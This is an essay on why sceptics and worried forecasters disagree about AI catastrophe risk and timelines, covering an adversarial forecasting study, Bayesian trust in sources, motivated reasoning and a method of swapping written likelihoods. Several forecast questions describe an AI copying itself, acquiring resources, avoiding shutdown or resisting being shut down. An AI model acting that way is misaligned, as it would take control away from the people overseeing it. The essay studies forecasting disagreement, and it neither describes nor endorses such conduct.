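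The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. They spent ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 of them and about an hour each on forecasts for four. Most of the forecasts were about events by 2030.

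The two sides hardly converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem.

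The best near-term question for reducing disagreement between sceptics and worried participants was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its effect for every possible pair from the two groups. The typical pair disagreed by 22.7 percentage points and could expect to disagree by 21.5 once they knew the answer, a reduction of only about 5%.

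Even that small effect came mostly from the possibility that METR would find nothing, which would have lowered the worried group's estimate from 25% to 23%. A positive finding would have raised the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find a single question that would reduce their disagreement much, because if one existed they would already disagree less.

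On some questions, the two groups would move in opposite directions. The table gives each group's median probability of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: yes / no | Sceptics: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
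| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two events (hour-long forecast) | 17% / 23% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| The same, in a ten-minute forecast | 37% / 23% | 0.3% / 0.1% |

In the hour-long forecasts, two deadly incidents would make the worried group less worried and the sceptics far more worried. A worried participant may already expect such incidents and hope that they would force governments to act, while a sceptic would learn that AI is more dangerous than they thought. But in the ten-minute forecasts, the incidents would make the worried group more worried. The groups were tiny, the wording may have differed, and the researchers inferred the "no" figures from participants' other answers, so none of these directions is very certain. The reversal is still a reason to distrust quick opinions about whether a piece of news is good or bad.

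Observers sometimes assign different likelihoods because an event is loosely described. Rosenberg and colleagues consider a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who fears AI may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may imagine an event that meets the definition only on a technicality. They would then be giving likelihoods for different events, and a more precise question would show how much they actually disagree.

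The study's sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the worried group's 88%. Much of the dispute between the groups was about what would happen after that, so the 5% can't be applied to disputes about timelines. Questions that resolve by 2030 should be more useful for testing a hypothesis that also ends in 2030.

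### Different beliefs about the source

In his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes explained how one message can make rational people's beliefs diverge. In his example, a public figure announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Viewers disagree about how likely he would be to say this if the drug were safe. Those who trust him become alarmed, and those who think he would have said it anyway barely react. For Jaynes, every probability depends on what a person already knows, including what they know about the speaker.

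The message also changes what people think of the speaker. Suppose an AI company announces that its new model can do research unaided. An honest company would announce this only if it were true, and a boastful one would announce it regardless. Before the announcement, one observer thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true and the company is 80% likely to be honest. Another puts these probabilities at 5% and 50%.

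| | Claim is true: before | after | Company is honest: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting observer | 50% | 83% | 80% | 67% |
| Doubting observer | 5% | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Both observers now believe the claim more, and neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from 45 points to 74. The doubting observer has mainly learned that the company boasts, and will hardly react to its next announcement. If the doubter thought companies made such claims more often when progress was poor, because they needed to reassure investors, the announcement would lower the doubter's belief in the claim.

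Independent checks can resolve this kind of dispute. Most of the argument about whether the Riemann proof was correct ended within days, because anyone could run the proof checker. Disagreement over METR's report on progress at Anthropic was harder to settle, because outsiders had to decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

People also disagree about which experts to trust. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would happen if at least three of five named AI alignment researchers said their estimate of the risk had halved. The median worried participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. This question would widen the gap more than any other near-term question, by about 10% for the typical pair. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Similarly, a well-known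 forecaster's new median date for AI timelines may be strong evidence to that person's readers and no evidence to anyone else.

### Motivated and careless reasoning

In the classic 1979 experiment on polarisation, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The students found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and on average they reported that their views had become stronger. In *Why Rational People Polarize*, Dorst cites the experiment as an example of people's tendency to interpret conflicting evidence as support for their own opinions.

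Part of the students' behaviour was reasonable, because a surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a bad study. Suppose a student is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. Suppose also that half of all studies are good and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are no better than a coin toss. After reading two studies with opposite results, the student should think there is a 55% chance that the study they agree with is good, and only a 26% chance that the other one is.

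But the student should still be exactly 80% sure. Each study has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer, so the probability of one result for each side is 0.7 × 0.3 if the death penalty deters murder and 0.3 × 0.7 if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. In this simple model, the student can therefore rationally rate the studies differently but can't rationally become more confident. That increase in confidence would be rational only if the student had a further belief that made the pair of results favour one side, as in the networks that Jern and colleagues analysed.

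Later work also casts doubt on how much the students' views moved. The students estimated the change themselves, and studies that measured attitudes before and after people read the evidence often found much less polarisation. Guess and Coppock, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three survey experiments and found no sign that evidence against people's views strengthened those views. Motivated reasoning may more often make people change their views too little than change them in the wrong direction.

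Conservation of expected evidence can serve as a test for motivated reasoning. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* points out that people violate this principle if they can predict which way their own views will shift on average, and that differences in background beliefs or trust don't excuse this. Dorst thinks people often can make such predictions and defends those who do by rejecting the standard Bayesian assumptions behind the principle. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* gives the example of ideological sorting, which makes beliefs drift predictably.

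A forecaster who joins an AI company or a circle of sceptics may expect to agree with their new colleagues within a year. If the colleagues know something the forecaster doesn't, the forecaster should move part of the way towards their view now. If the forecaster expects only social pressure, they should plan to discount it.

### Where opposing camps expect the same things

Disputes over releases are hardest to settle when both sides predicted the same release. In April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. *AI 2027* appeared the same month. That July, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

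*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement published by Asterisk, describes where the two camps agreed. Both expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Both thought "strong AGI" (AI that can do virtually everything people can do) would probably not arrive before 2029. For the *AI 2027* forecasters this was a close call, with medians of 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2033 for Thomas Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland.

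A record benchmark score and a story about an AI booking the wrong flight therefore both have likelihood ratios near 1 between these two views. The camps disagree about what the scores measure. Kapoor and Narayanan think a model could beat people on a coding benchmark and still be unable to replace software engineers, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* forecasters accept that benchmarks differ from real work but think the gap is smaller. They treat some tests of AI research skills as important evidence about when AI will automate that research.

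The statement also suggests that measurements of how much AI speeds up research distinguish between the two views better than almost any benchmark. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside obstacles to limit it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. By November 2026 the two sides agreed on less, because METR's report on Anthropic had moved Lifland and his colleagues to much earlier dates.

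The camps said they were working together on measures that would show early which of their two futures was unfolding. Earlier collaborations between opponents suggest that expectations should be modest. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had tried such a collaboration. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and about 41% said it was complicated.

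### Writing the likelihoods down

Two people who keep disagreeing about releases can find out why by writing down their numbers before the next one:

1. They agree on a list of outcomes, including "something else", and on who will measure them.
2. Each writes down a prior for the short, middle and long hypotheses.
3. Each writes down the likelihood of every outcome under each hypothesis.
4. After the release, they calculate both updates, then repeat the calculation with each person's priors and the other's likelihoods.

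Suppose Ann's priors for the three hypotheses are 50%, 40% and 10%, and Ben's are 10%, 40% and 50%. Ann had written down likelihoods of 50%, 40% and 20% for the outcome that occurs, and Ben had written down 20%, 40% and 40%. Swapping their numbers gives these probabilities of AGI by 2030.

| | With Ann's likelihoods | With Ben's likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's priors (50% by 2030) | 58% | 33% |
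| Ben's priors (10% by 2030) | 16% | 5% |

Ann's likelihoods raise both people's estimates and Ben's lower both, so the difference in likelihoods explains why their estimates moved in opposite directions. They should argue about pathways or about what the test measures, and can leave their priors aside. If swapping the priors had reversed the direction instead, they would have had little to argue about in this release.

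Two observers can check whether they disagree about the source by each adding a second set of likelihoods, for the same result confirmed by a tester they both trust. If these likelihoods agree but their likelihoods for the company's own announcement don't, an independent test is the quickest way to resolve the dispute.

Sometimes a person's announced change of mind won't match the likelihoods they wrote down. They may have noticed something that wasn't on the list, which is a good reason to revise the numbers openly. But if they revise them after every release, always in favor of their original view, the most likely explanation is motivated reasoning. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, observes that it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another. Each person should therefore also let the other check the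 likelihoods they wrote for the hypothesis they don't believe.

The same numbers can be used to compare the two forecasters. Ann had given the outcome a total probability of 43% (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2), and Ben had given it 38%. An onlooker who began with equal trust in both should now favour Ann's forecasts by 43 to 38, a ratio of 1.1. One release isn't enough to decide between them, but the ratios from successive releases can be multiplied together, as long as each new forecast takes account of the earlier results. An observer who keeps giving the actual outcomes lower probabilities than a rival does will steadily lose the onlooker's trust, however well they explain each release afterwards.
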